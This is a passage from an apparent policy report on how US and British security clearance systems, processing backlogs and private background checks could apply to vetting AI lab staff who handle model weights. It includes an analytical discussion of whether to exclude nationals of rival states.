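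The government then looks at who owns the lab. The Defense Department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does this for an estimated 90 to 95% of US classified contracts, according to GAO. It checks whether any foreign interest has enough power over the company to expose classified information or harm the contract. A foreign fund with a small stake and no say over the board may raise little concern. If the fund can choose directors, the lab remains ineligible until it has safeguards in place that satisfy the government.

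DCSA's *Facility Clearance Roadmap* says the agency also holds an orientation meeting and waits for decisions on the key managers before it issues the clearance. Many companies are delayed much earlier, when they apply. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers, that DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 of these applications a year and returns 67% as incomplete.

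A lab could try to limit how much of the company needs a clearance by putting its classified work in a subsidiary, since the government assesses parent companies and subsidiaries separately. Officials may decide that the parent needs a clearance too. An agency can also sponsor a limited facility clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract if it formally accepts the risk.

### The engineer's case

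Dana fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about her life, contacts and finances. A new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire is gradually replacing this form. The lab's security officer checks that her answers are complete, but the Code of Federal Regulations bars the officer from sharing them within the company or using them for anything else. If Dana lists a large debt, for example, the officer can't tell the lab's insider threat team.

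The lab also sends in Dana's fingerprints. If she is still working elsewhere, the lab can start her case once she has accepted a written job offer, as long as she will begin the job within 45 days of becoming eligible.

A candidate may not have to wait for the full investigation. Under the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued jointly by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the government's personnel office, an agency can make a preliminary decision after the most informative record checks. One kind of preliminary decision lets the person begin work, and the other grants temporary access to classified information, usually called an interim clearance. In *What DCSA Actually Does*, Jones counts more than 144,000 preliminary decisions of both kinds in 2025.

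The government grants an interim clearance only if it has found nothing that calls the person's eligibility into question. The clearance normally lasts no more than a year, and the holder can't appeal if the government withdraws it. The government might deny Dana an interim clearance because her parents live in Shanghai, even if it later grants her a final one.

DCSA then investigates. One tier of investigation covers Confidential and Secret, and a more demanding one covers Top Secret and a category of intelligence material called sensitive compartmented information. Investigators use automated record checks wherever they can, and any interviews focus on matters that could affect the decision. They don't recheck a degree that an earlier investigation confirmed. Some agencies also require a polygraph. This stage often takes up most of the wait.

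Next, an adjudicator decides whether to trust her, using the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD 4, 2017). They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. The adjudicator is supposed to consider the whole person, including how serious and recent any problem is and how old she was at the time, but one serious problem can be enough for a refusal.

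Dana's birthplace cannot count against her, because SEAD 4 bars discrimination by national origin, but her ties to her parents can. The adjudicator has to ask whether her contact with them creates a heightened risk that someone could pressure or manipulate her, and whether China is known to target Americans for secrets. Two colleagues with equally close families abroad could therefore get different decisions, depending on the country. It would help Dana if her parents had no official positions and she had deep, longstanding ties in the United States.

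Under SEAD 4, adjudicators must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security". The government therefore accepts turning away more loyal people in order to clear fewer disloyal ones. This hurts an AI lab if the people turned away are hard to replace. LawAI, a legal research organisation, warns in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the standards on drug use may disqualify or discourage AI experts, especially in Silicon Valley.

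An adjudicator can also approve someone with a warning, or recommend an exception if the agency can manage a specific risk. If the preliminary decision is against Dana, she receives a statement of reasons and can contest it. Jones notes that the directive governing DCSA gives DCSA the power to grant or suspend a contractor employee's eligibility, but doesn't list the power to deny or revoke it.

If the answer is yes, Dana signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the lab gives her only the classified information her work requires. She enters continuous vetting and, under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), submits a new questionnaire every five years. ODNI tells agencies to stop this vetting when a person no longer works for the government or on its behalf. The government could therefore stop monitoring Dana when the contract ends, just as she returns to work on the lab's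 commercial weights.

### The Energy Department's Q and L clearances

The Department of Energy, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, grants its own clearances, called Q and L. Q requires the same tier of investigation as Top Secret, and L the same tier as Secret. The department also applies the same 13 guidelines, according to the Federal Register (2017).

The main difference is that these clearances can cover access to special nuclear material, such as plutonium, as well as classified information. Because they protect a dangerous thing as well as secrets about it, they are closer than an ordinary clearance to what a lab needs for model weights. But a lab can't use them for that purpose. According to *Scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the department's rules apply to its own staff, its contractors, holders of its access permits and people the Secretary of Energy designates.

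### Why a lab can't clear everyone who handles its weights

A company can request a clearance only for someone who needs classified information to carry out a classified contract or other government requirement. A business cannot buy a clearance in case it needs one later, according to *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance*. The company must also keep the number of requests to a minimum, and the Code of Federal Regulations forbids using them to build "a cache of cleared employees".

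The value of the weights makes no difference, and the lab can't get round the rule by offering to pay for the investigations.

| Person at an AI lab | Can the lab request a clearance? |
|---|---|
| US citizen who maintains a model on a classified government network | Yes, if the work requires classified information |
| Chief executive, security officer or insider threat official at a lab seeking a facility clearance | Yes; the facility clearance depends on it |
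| US citizen who manages the commercial weights and does no classified work | No |
| US citizen hired for a classified contract who has not started yet | Yes, after accepting a written offer |
| Employee of a subcontractor | No; the subcontractor has to make the request |
| Green card holder working on a classified contract | No, though the government may grant limited access in rare cases |

Some people fall into two of these groups. If Dana maintains the government's copy of the model and also has access to the commercial weights, her clearance gives the lab some reassurance. The lab could give more of its weight-access roles to cleared staff, but the number of people it can clear still depends on how much classified work it has. A lab might have 30 people who can copy its weights and a government contract that needs only four of them to do classified work.

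Employees of some companies that don't mainly do government work can already get clearances. The Department of Homeland Security has a separate programme for critical infrastructure, and the Code of Federal Regulations mentions banks and power plants among the companies whose employees the programme can clear. These clearances are for access to classified information, so the programme isn't a general vetting service for protecting a company's own assets. Some policy researchers want the government to offer AI labs something closer to such a service.

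### Limited access for people without US citizenship

ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* traces the rule that only US citizens can hold a clearance to Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton issued in 1995. LawAI says the rule excludes a significant portion of the AI experts in the United States.

The exception is the Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which lets a non-citizen see specified classified information for a particular contract. It is available only if the person has unique or unusual expertise that the contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable US citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request.

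According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, before the investigation can begin, the lab must get either an export licence or a written decision that the government may disclose the information to the researcher. It also needs the endorsement of the official in charge of the programme. Before DCSA grants the LAA, the lab must supply an approved technology control plan, which sets out who may reach export-controlled technology and under what safeguards. The researcher goes through a Tier 5 investigation, the kind used for Top Secret, even though an LAA can never go above Secret.

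The LAA also excludes intelligence information, nuclear weapon design secrets, and anything the government has not approved for release to the person's own country. It might still be useful to a Canadian researcher, but it is probably close to worthless for a Chinese researcher, because an official would have to agree that China could have the information. Non-citizens cannot get an interim clearance while they wait, and the LAA ends with the project.

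DCSA's guidance gives no count of LAAs, but these conditions must make them uncommon. Even several would do little to help a lab reach SL5, for which RAND recommends protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material.

### Why employers want people who are already cleared

When a cleared person changes jobs, the government usually accepts the existing clearance if the earlier investigation was thorough enough for the new post. Under this principle, called reciprocity, it doesn't investigate or adjudicate the person again unless it learns of significant adverse information that nobody has yet considered.

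This makes cleared people very attractive to companies with classified contracts. An engineer with a current clearance can start work much sooner than a capable engineer who must first wait for a decision that may go against her. Job boards including ClearanceJobs and ClearedJobs.Net serve this market. An AI lab that wants cleared security specialists has to compete with defence contractors for them.

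According to DCSA's 2026 guidance, agencies do not yet recognise one another's enrolments in continuous vetting, which can complicate reciprocity. If DCSA can't confirm that a person is enrolled, it asks for a new questionnaire.

A lab with no classified work gets much less from hiring someone with a clearance. It can't take over as her sponsor, read her investigation file or receive alerts about her. It knows only that she once passed the government's vetting, as had most of the spies in Herbig's study. A lab with occasional government contracts benefits more. If Dana stays there and later needs classified access again, the lab can restore it without a new investigation, provided that she is still eligible, her last investigation is current and nothing new has come up against her.

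### How British vetting differs

Britain also requires a sponsor, so a British engineer can't apply alone. The main levels are the Counter-Terrorist Check, the Security Check for regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting for frequent access to Top Secret material. Vetters usually expect applicants to have lived in Britain for about three years for the first level, five for the second and ten for the third, so there is enough of a record to check, though they can make exceptions.

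Citizenship matters less in Britain than in the United States. Some British posts are open only to British nationals, but a foreign national who has lived in the country long enough can often get a Security Check. A French researcher who has spent six years in London might therefore qualify for regular access to Secret material, while the same researcher with six years in San Francisco and a green card could get at most a Limited Access Authorization (LAA).

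## How long does a clearance take, and is there still a backlog?

A Top Secret clearance for an employee of a private company takes about eight months on average, and a Secret clearance about six and a half. DCSA gave these figures at the latest meeting of NISPPAC, a committee where officials and contractors discuss the clearance system. According to ClearanceJobs, the Top Secret average of 243 days consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. The Secret average is 197 days, including 117 to adjudicate.

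If a lab submitted a Top Secret case for Dana on 1 January and it took the average time, she would get a decision around 1 September. Investigators would finish in late April, and adjudication would take another four months.

Many people can start work earlier, after a preliminary decision. The Performance Accountability Council put the average wait for that decision in April to June 2026 at 24 days for High Risk posts and 11 days for Moderate Risk posts. High Risk posts include those requiring Top Secret clearance, and Moderate Risk posts include those requiring Secret, but both categories also include posts with no access to secrets. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, found no published average for the interim clearances that company staff need. For someone who already holds a clearance, the Defense Department takes about two days to accept the earlier decision.

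### Why the published figures disagree

Most other published figures are shorter. Some put a Top Secret case at 57 days or 205 days, while ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for company staff in the last quarter of 2025. All three figures come from official data, but they cover different people and different parts of the process.

The table uses US fiscal quarters. Fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, so its third quarter (Q3) was April to June 2026.

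| Days, Top Secret / Secret | What the clock covers | Whose cases | Quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 243 / 197 | Whole process | Company staff, all cases | Latest, about Q3 | ClearanceJobs |
| 227 / 156 | Whole process | Company staff, fastest 90% | Q1 | ClearanceJobs |
| 146 / 82 (projected) | Whole process | Government-wide, fastest 90% | Q3 | Performance Accountability Council |
| 148 / 85 | Whole process | Government-wide, fastest 90% | Q2 | Performance Accountability Council |
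| 205 / 92 | Whole process | Government-wide, fastest 90% | Q1 | Performance Accountability Council |
| 82 / 57 | Investigation only | DCSA, all cases | Q3 | Performance Accountability Council |
| 67 / 49 | Investigation only | DCSA, fastest 90% | Q3 | Performance Accountability Council |
| 57 / 44, later restated as 90 / 51 | Investigation only | DCSA, fastest 90% | Q2 | Performance Accountability Council |

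The government's eventual target for the whole process is 75 days for High Risk cases and 40 for Moderate Risk cases. The 57-day figure leaves out the start of the case and the adjudication, so it doesn't show that the target has been met. The 205-day figure covers the whole process but excludes the slowest tenth of cases.

Company staff wait longer for clearances than the government-wide average. In Q1, their Top Secret cases took 22 days longer and their Secret cases 64 days longer, with the slowest 10% of cases excluded from both averages. The company figures are therefore more useful for an AI lab's planning.

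Average clearance times are much shorter when the slowest tenth of cases is left out. Congress introduced that method in 2004, and in Q3 the Performance Accountability Council began replacing it with an average of all cases. Top Secret investigations averaged 67 days by the old method and 82 by the new one. If both averages are drawn from the same set of cases, the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days for the investigation alone. An AI researcher with relatives in several countries and years of foreign addresses could easily be in that group.

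The change also makes it impossible to tell from the company figures whether waits grew between Q1 and Q3. The Top Secret figure rose from 227 to 243, but the newer figure includes the slow cases, which would have raised it even if nothing else had changed.

Officials also revise old numbers. In its report for January to March, the Performance Accountability Council said Top Secret investigations took 57 days "by the end of the quarter", but three months later it gave 90 days for the same quarter. The first number may have covered only the last few weeks and the second the whole quarter, but the council doesn't explain the difference. Jones found that the council had also lowered the government-wide Secret figure for Q1 from 104 days to 92 without mentioning it.

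Older figures are less reliable, and much of what officials told Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness statistics it checked were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. The sample covered seven agencies in one quarter of 2024, so the percentage may not hold for the whole government. But most of the errors came from a single calculation mistake, which affected the reported timing of 95% of clearances across the government.

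Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onward. The 2026 figures should be free of that mistake, but the mistake makes comparisons with earlier years harder. *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Czyz, 2026), said that average times for Top Secret clearances generally grew longer between fiscal 2022 and 2025, though some of that rise may come from the correction.

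### The backlog since 2018

The inventory of open investigations reached 725,000 in April 2018, according to GovCIO Media's *NBIB Drastically Cuts Backlog Amid Merger with DOD*. It had fallen to about 450,000 by the time the government was moving the work to the Defense Department. These totals include reinvestigations, which the government left out of later counts, so comparing them with those counts makes the decline look a little larger than it was.

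By 2024 the inventory was growing again, and in September it stood at 291,200 (Smith, 2025). Top Secret investigations were taking an average of 169 days, against a goal of 80, according to Federal News Network's *DCSA ‘tiger team’ digs into growing background investigations backlog*.

The inventory then fell throughout 2025. At the end of the year the Performance Accountability Council counted about 117,000 cases, 56% fewer than in January, and later revised the count to 109,000. In testimony to Congress on DCSA's behalf, Overbaugh (*Overbaugh Written Statement*, 2026) put the January 2026 inventory at about 100,000 and called it an all-time low.

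Demand picked up in February, including from companies, and the inventory grew with it. The Performance Accountability Council gave a total of 121,000 cases in its main report for April to June but more than 152,000 in the supplement. It attributes the growth to requests from the military and other agencies and to continuous vetting alerts that needed an investigator. Probably only the larger total includes the 27,000 cases from those alerts, since adding them to 121,000 gives 148,000.

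Part of this inventory is normal workload rather than backlog, because even an agency that meets its targets always has some cases open. The Performance Accountability Council puts the yearly volume of initial investigations at about 142,000 for Top Secret and 399,000 for Secret, or roughly 390 and 1,090 a day. The targets for the investigation stage are 45 days for Top Secret and 15 for Secret. If DCSA met them, about 34,000 of these cases would be open at any time. At the Q3 averages of 82 and 57 days, about 94,000 are open.

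By that standard, around 60,000 cases are backlog. The estimate is rough because it assumes cases arrive at a steady rate and leaves out investigations for other kinds of post. DCSA had a looser goal of about 80,000 open cases by the end of September 2026, and the June inventory was about 40,000 above it. So there is still a backlog, though much smaller than in 2018.

### What causes the delays

A shortage of investigators was part of the problem in 2024. That year DCSA set up a "tiger team" of staff to find out what was slowing cases down. ClearanceJobs Blog's *DCSA Implements Corrective Measures to Tackle Increased Investigation Inventory and Timeliness* lists the team's recommendations, which were to keep hiring federal field investigators (their number had already grown by 13%), add contract investigators (more than 500 were in the pipeline) and authorise more overtime. DCSA's director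 approved a first set of proposals in December 2024, and by the following spring the agency was crediting the team's work for a 24% fall in its inventory of cases.

Investigations got much faster afterwards. The fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations took an average of 157 days in the summer of 2025 and 67 days in the spring of 2026. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from extra investigators and how much from simpler procedures. The federal workforce also shrank during this period, which may have reduced how many people needed vetting.

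For company staff, adjudication is now the longest stage. In March, LaToya Coleman, speaking for industry, asked DCSA why adjudication times were growing (NISPPAC minutes, 2026). Faster investigations may be one cause, because investigators who clear old cases quickly send adjudicators more files at once. If so, hiring more investigators would now do little for a lab unless DCSA also hired adjudicators.

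Agencies automate some of the simpler decisions. The Performance Accountability Council counted more than 102,000 automated favourable adjudications across 34 agencies in 2025. The rules the council describes cover Secret-level cases and some public posts, where the check has found few or no problems. Automation probably helps Top Secret applicants only indirectly, by giving adjudicators more time for the harder cases.

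Incomplete paperwork delays a small share of applicants and adds little to the average wait. In Q3, investigators sent back 2.9% of cases for problems such as missing fingerprints, and each took an average of 12.5 days to fix. Averaged over all cases, the delay is less than half a day. A lab can at least avoid this delay by checking its own submissions.

Government shutdowns also interrupt the process. The Performance Accountability Council thinks the shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 limited preliminary decisions that quarter. But the inventory of investigations kept falling during those three months, so the shutdown doesn't explain the wider backlog.

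The longest-running cause is a computer system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS). In 2015 hackers broke into the government's personnel systems and exposed the vetting files of more than 22 million people. The Defense Department began building NBIS the next year to replace the old systems, and expected to finish in 2019. According to Czyz, the department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems by the end of fiscal 2024, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. DCSA paused development in 2024 to rethink its approach and now plans to modernise the old systems instead of replacing them entirely. It aims to finish in fiscal 2027.

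GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. DCSA hasn't identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, and it hasn't formally analysed the risks to its dates. NBIS officials replied that they manage the work in short cycles, which a fixed chain of critical tasks would misrepresent. Recent delays give some support to GAO's criticism. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the government postponed at least 46% of the NBIS-related milestones in its vetting reform. It now plans to complete that reform by the end of fiscal 2028, two years later than it had planned.

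Still, the delay to NBIS can't be the main reason for the size of the inventory, which more than halved in 2025 while the system remained unfinished. The delay may matter more for adjudication, since officials expect NBIS to support automatic decisions on low-risk cases. It may also matter for continuous vetting, because DCSA still handles alerts on the older systems, and the number that someone must review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the spring of 2025.

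### What 5,000 AI lab staff would add

If an AI lab asked the government to clear all 5,000 of its employees, it would add about 4% to the 121,000 open cases. The workload would grow by more than 4%, because the open cases include simpler investigations, while a lab protecting its weights against foreign states would want Top Secret investigations, which take more labour than the average case.

A more useful comparison for the 5,000 is the 142,000 Top Secret investigations in a year. At that rate, investigating the 5,000 would take DCSA's entire Top Secret capacity for about 13 days. AI staff could be harder than usual to investigate, because many have studied or worked abroad or have foreign relatives, so the last column assumes that each takes twice the usual work.

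| Staff needing Top Secret | Share of the 121,000 open cases | Share of a year's Top Secret investigations | Days of DCSA's Top Secret capacity | The same, if each case takes twice the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, at one lab | 0.02% | 0.02% | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| 5,000, at one lab | 4% | 3.5% | 13 | 26 |
| 25,000, at five labs | 21% | 18% | 64 | 128 |

DCSA could handle one large lab's requests without much difficulty, particularly if the lab spread them over a year. Five labs applying together would be a serious burden, and many of the interviews would be in the San Francisco area, where DCSA might have too few investigators. The calculation also leaves out adjudication, which is already the slower stage for company staff. DCSA doesn't say how many more cases its adjudicators could take.

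A lab that sought clearances for only the 30 people who can copy its weights would not noticeably lengthen the queue, but they would still wait about eight months on average. Even if DCSA met its target, they would wait two and a half months.

A lab without a facility clearance would have to get one as well. DCSA aims to finish vetting 90% of companies, including checks on their foreign ownership, within 14 days of receiving a complete application, and the rest within 30. It allows an average of 45 more days to put any required safeguards in place. These are goals, so a lab may wait longer.

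For most AI staff, though, the rules on who can be considered for a clearance are probably a bigger obstacle than the wait. If 50 of the lab's 5,000 employees do classified government work, and 10 of those 50 are foreign nationals, the lab can normally request only 40 clearances, or 0.03% of the inventory. If DCSA halved its processing times, those 40 would start work months earlier, but the other 4,960 would still have no clearance.

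## How can foreign-born researchers be screened without a government investigation?

Most foreign-born researchers at AI labs don't do classified work, so a lab that wants to vet them has to do most of the vetting without the government. They may also be a large part of its research staff. *Voices of Innovation*, a July 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that about 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. The study covered 217 people who ranked highest for publications, citations or overall impact between 2010 and 2021. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from Britain and 9 from Taiwan.

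That group isn't much like the staff of an AI lab. About three-quarters of the 217 worked at universities while they were publishing, and most were late in their careers or had retired. CSET also counted anyone who had studied for a degree abroad, so the 70% would include an American with a master's from Toronto.

Newer counts cover researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and treat the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that China's share of these researchers worldwide rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* reported that China's share of those working in the United States rose from 27% to 38% over the same period. MacroPolo, a think tank, has since closed, but The Economist applied its method to the December 2025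 conference. It found that China's share was about half worldwide and roughly 35% at American institutions, where about the same share had an American first degree.

Fewer figures exist for the labs themselves. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half as being from China.

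Some published numbers are wrong or out of date. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) says MacroPolo found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work in the United States. That is hard to reconcile with The Economist's count, in which 68% of the authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China.

None of these counts records citizenship. Someone with a first degree from Beijing may have been a US citizen for twenty years. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the opposite example of Ricky Wang, who worked on the video model Sora. He grew up in China but counts as American because he took his first degree at Berkeley. The published figures therefore can't show how many employees a rule about foreign nationals would affect.

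### What an employer can't check from abroad

A screening firm can search court records and call former managers when an applicant grew up in Ohio. Similar records exist for an applicant who grew up in Wuhan, but the lab may be able to get them only through her. It then has to judge whether a police certificate is genuine without ever having dealt with the force that issued it.

Even a genuine certificate proves little if the applicant works for the state that issued it, because that state's intelligence service can arrange a clean police record and ask a state university to confirm a degree. Foreign records are therefore much more useful for catching ordinary fraud than for catching spies.

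References have a similar weakness. A professor in Beijing may not feel free to tell an American lab about a former student's military research, and the lab can't easily know whether he is holding something back. Someone who supervised the applicant in Pittsburgh or Zurich can speak more freely, but may know nothing about her life before she arrived.

Governments also make mistakes in screening, despite having far more access. An earlier edition of Herbig's study of American spies included 11 recent cases, nine of them involving people with clearances. The Washington Times (2008) reported that three of the nine hid parts of their past, invented identities or used false documents when they applied.

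Relatives are even harder to assess. The lab can ask an employee where her parents live and what they do, but it can't know whether an official visited them last week. She may not know either, or may be too frightened to say.

Some states also have direct power over the researchers. In 2026 China began requiring some people who work on AI at private firms to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, which cites Bloomberg. The authorities reportedly chose people by their importance to China's AI ambitions, and have not published a list of the jobs covered. A Chinese researcher at an American lab who is thinking of moving home, even for a year, has to consider that she might not be able to leave again.

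Foreign-born researchers commonly receive money from their home governments, and it is usually innocent. The Economist reports that China's Qiming Plan, which tries to attract researchers back from abroad, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Many people look into such offers with no intention of stealing, and a scholarship someone accepted at 22 is weak evidence about her loyalty at 35. The lab would learn more from the funding contract, which might require her to return home or share her results, but it will see the contract only if she provides it.

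### What a lab can find out for itself

Many foreign-born applicants have lived in the United States for years. Someone finishing an American doctorate, for example, has an American supervisor, landlord and bank, so the lab can check her time in the country in the usual way. The lab can also confirm that the person who turns up for work is the one it interviewed, which matters because some applicants use false identities.

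AI researchers also leave an unusually good public record. Their papers list co-authors, employers and often funders. A reader who knows the field and the language can use them to find out whether an applicant used to work with a military laboratory. Interviewers can also ask the applicant to explain the papers, which an impostor using another researcher's name and publications will probably struggle to do.

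Company registers show some directors and shareholders. A search of them when Google hired Linwei Ding would have found nothing, because his Chinese company didn't exist yet, but a yearly search might have found it.

Searches like these also produce false alarms. Thousands of people share the romanised name Wei Zhang, so a careless searcher can attribute a stranger's military research to an applicant. Searching for the name in Chinese characters and confirming the match with a date of birth or a former employer makes these mistakes less likely.

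Professional ties to China are also too common to be strong evidence of risk on their own. CSET found that top US-based AI researchers of every background collaborated more often with researchers in China than in any other foreign country. A lab that treated every co-author in China as a warning sign would have to investigate many of its American-born staff as well.

An interview lets the lab ask about things that public records leave out, such as outside work, offers of money and contact with officials. The researcher can lie, but the lab can compare the answers with what it learns later.

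### The test of substantive contacts

The lab still has to decide which ties matter. It can borrow a test from section 126.18 of the US arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The text is in the eCFR under *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*.

The rule applies to foreign organisations that the United States allows to receive unclassified military equipment or technical data. Suppose a British company with that permission employs an engineer who is a citizen of both Britain and China. It can share the data with him without further US approval if he holds a British security clearance, or if it screens him for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and he signs a non-disclosure agreement. An American AI lab can copy this screening, but the rule gives it no legal permission to share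 anything.

The contacts that count include:

- regular travel to a restricted country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued allegiance to it
- business relationships with people there
- a home there
- a salary or other continuing payment from there

Other behaviour that suggests the employee might pass technology on also counts. Nationality doesn't by itself rule anyone out.

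Under this test, a company must presume that an employee is a risk if he has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China, unless the State Department decides otherwise. Read literally, "contact with nationals" could include a weekly call to a parent who is a Chinese national. Nationality still matters, because people who are citizens only of NATO or EU countries, or of a few other allies, can qualify under a separate exemption that has no contacts test.

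The government described the test less strictly when it adopted the rule. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) says that the department didn't intend to refuse access only because of family relationships that posed no risk of diversion. Contact with foreign officials would get closer scrutiny, even if the official was a relative. Travel wouldn't automatically disqualify anyone, but employees would have to disclose it fully so that someone could assess the risk case by case.

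One critic wanted to keep the older test of nationality or birthplace, citing the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The State Department replied that all three were naturalised US citizens, so the change would not have affected their cases, and that all three would have failed the contacts test anyway. But a company applying that test before the prosecutions would have had to discover contacts that a spy has good reason to hide.

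### Matching the check to the job

Just Security proposes that labs use the contacts test only for staff with more sensitive access. For most employees, labs would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also have their contacts reviewed. The few who could move the weights or disable safeguards would get something closer to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

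Tomás, the first of three invented employees, is a Chilean on a temporary work visa who designs the lab's phone app and uses only models that are already public. The lab confirms his identity and status and checks his name against the lists, but it doesn't need to ask about his relatives.

Jing is a Chinese citizen on the same kind of visa, and she works with unreleased models. She visits her parents in Chengdu every year and is finishing a paper with her old professor there. The lab asks who she sees on these trips and whether anyone pays her, and it looks into the professor's funding. Her parents are retired teachers, and the professor seems to have no military projects. The lab approves her, asks her to report future travel, and logs her prompts and the models' outputs.

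Her nationality still keeps her off tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, regardless of her contacts. Some of the output might legally be arms data, and Just Security notes that US policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals to receive such data.

Anil was born in India and is now a US citizen. He maintains the servers that store the weights, so he gets the strictest check of the three. The lab learns that he owes $200,000 from a failed business and that he advises a company in Dubai. It could ask him to give up the advisory role, and require a second engineer to approve anything he copies until he has dealt with the debt.

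The scheme's main advantage is that Anil's citizenship doesn't exempt him from screening. Its main weakness is that the lab relies heavily on what Jing and Anil choose to tell it. Employment and privacy law also limits what the lab can ask and how it can use the answers.

Just Security doesn't estimate how much work this would take. Suppose a lab with 5,000 employees has 500 people in jobs like Jing's and 30 in jobs like Anil's. If a contacts review takes three working days and the strictest check takes ten, the first round needs 1,800 days of work. Eight investigators could finish it in about a year. If they started with Anil and the other 29, those checks would take less than two months.

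### Firms that sell background research

A lab can pay an outside firm for some of this work. Strider, an American company, searches public records for links between people or organisations and foreign governments, and sells the results. Such a firm can employ people who read Chinese, Russian or Persian and know how each country's records work, which most labs can't do themselves.

These firms have a commercial interest in their customers being worried. According to Constantin, Strider's chief executive says that hostile states target big technology companies the same way they target countries. This may be true, but Strider would also sell more reports if labs believed it.

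There seems to be no independent public test of how often Strider's reports miss a real tie or attribute one to the wrong person. Before relying on the reports, a lab could run a small test of its own by submitting the names of volunteers whose histories it already knows, including some with common names, and comparing the reports with those histories. This would measure errors about ties, but not whether people with those ties are more likely to steal.

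### The case for excluding nationals of rival states

Some officials would prefer not to rely on individual checks. Mint reported that members of the Trump administration have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a national security vulnerability. According to Just Security, officials also suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order.

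Anthropic briefly had to apply something like this ban. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. The order covered Canadians as well as Chinese citizens, so it was much broader than a rule about rival states. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, including for its own employees who were foreign persons. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

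A narrower rule would exclude nationals of a few rival states from the most sensitive jobs. The best argument for it is that a Chinese researcher may be completely honest when the lab screens her and stay honest until an official threatens her parents. China also controls the records the lab would need to check, so individual vetting is least reliable in the cases that matter most.

Coercion was rare among the spies in Herbig's study, but they were all US citizens. A foreign national's family is more often within reach of the state concerned, so the finding may not apply to foreign nationals.

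A nationality rule is also quick to apply, since the lab only has to check passports. If only 30 people can copy the weights, the lab needs to find just 30 people whose nationality the rule allows, and everyone else can keep working as before.

Spy statistics appear to support excluding foreign-born researchers. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) counted 1,485 people identified as spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born and 583 native-born. His employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, favours freer immigration, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the foreign share. Nowrasteh estimates the annual chance that a person spied and was identified at about 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans and 1 in 404,000 for people born in China, roughly 32 times as high.

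Suppose 1,000 of a lab's 5,000 employees were born in China and five of the 5,000 are disloyal. If the Chinese-born employees were 32 times as likely as everyone else to be disloyal, they would account for 4.4 of the five on average. Excluding all 1,000 would remove most of the threat, along with about 996 loyal people. If they were only five times as likely, excluding them would remove 2.8 of the five on average, along with about 997 loyal people.

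The true ratio inside a lab is probably well below 32. Nowrasteh's rates compare whole populations, and Chinese immigrants are more likely than other Americans to work in research and engineering, where they have access to secrets. Comparing engineers with engineers would be fairer. The authorities may also scrutinise Chinese suspects more closely. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) examined unequal treatment in such cases. Kim worked with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation with a stake in the question.

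When an ethnic Chinese person applies for a job, a lab needs to know what share of ethnic Chinese people spy. Weaker arguments for exclusion are based instead on the share of China's spies who are ethnic Chinese. For example, Washington Examiner's *How hostile nations use US legal residency to spy* argues that all but a few Chinese spy cases involve ethnic Chinese people in some way. Even if that's true, it doesn't show how likely an applicant is to spy. Nowrasteh also found 276 people who spied for China but only 184 spies who were born there, so at least 92 of China's spies were born elsewhere.

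### The case for judging individuals

Opponents of exclusion argue first that spying is rare. At Nowrasteh's rate, 1,000 employees born in China would produce one identified spy about every 400 years. That rate is far too low for an AI lab, which is a much more attractive target than most workplaces, but even a rate a hundred times higher would leave nearly all of the 1,000 innocent.

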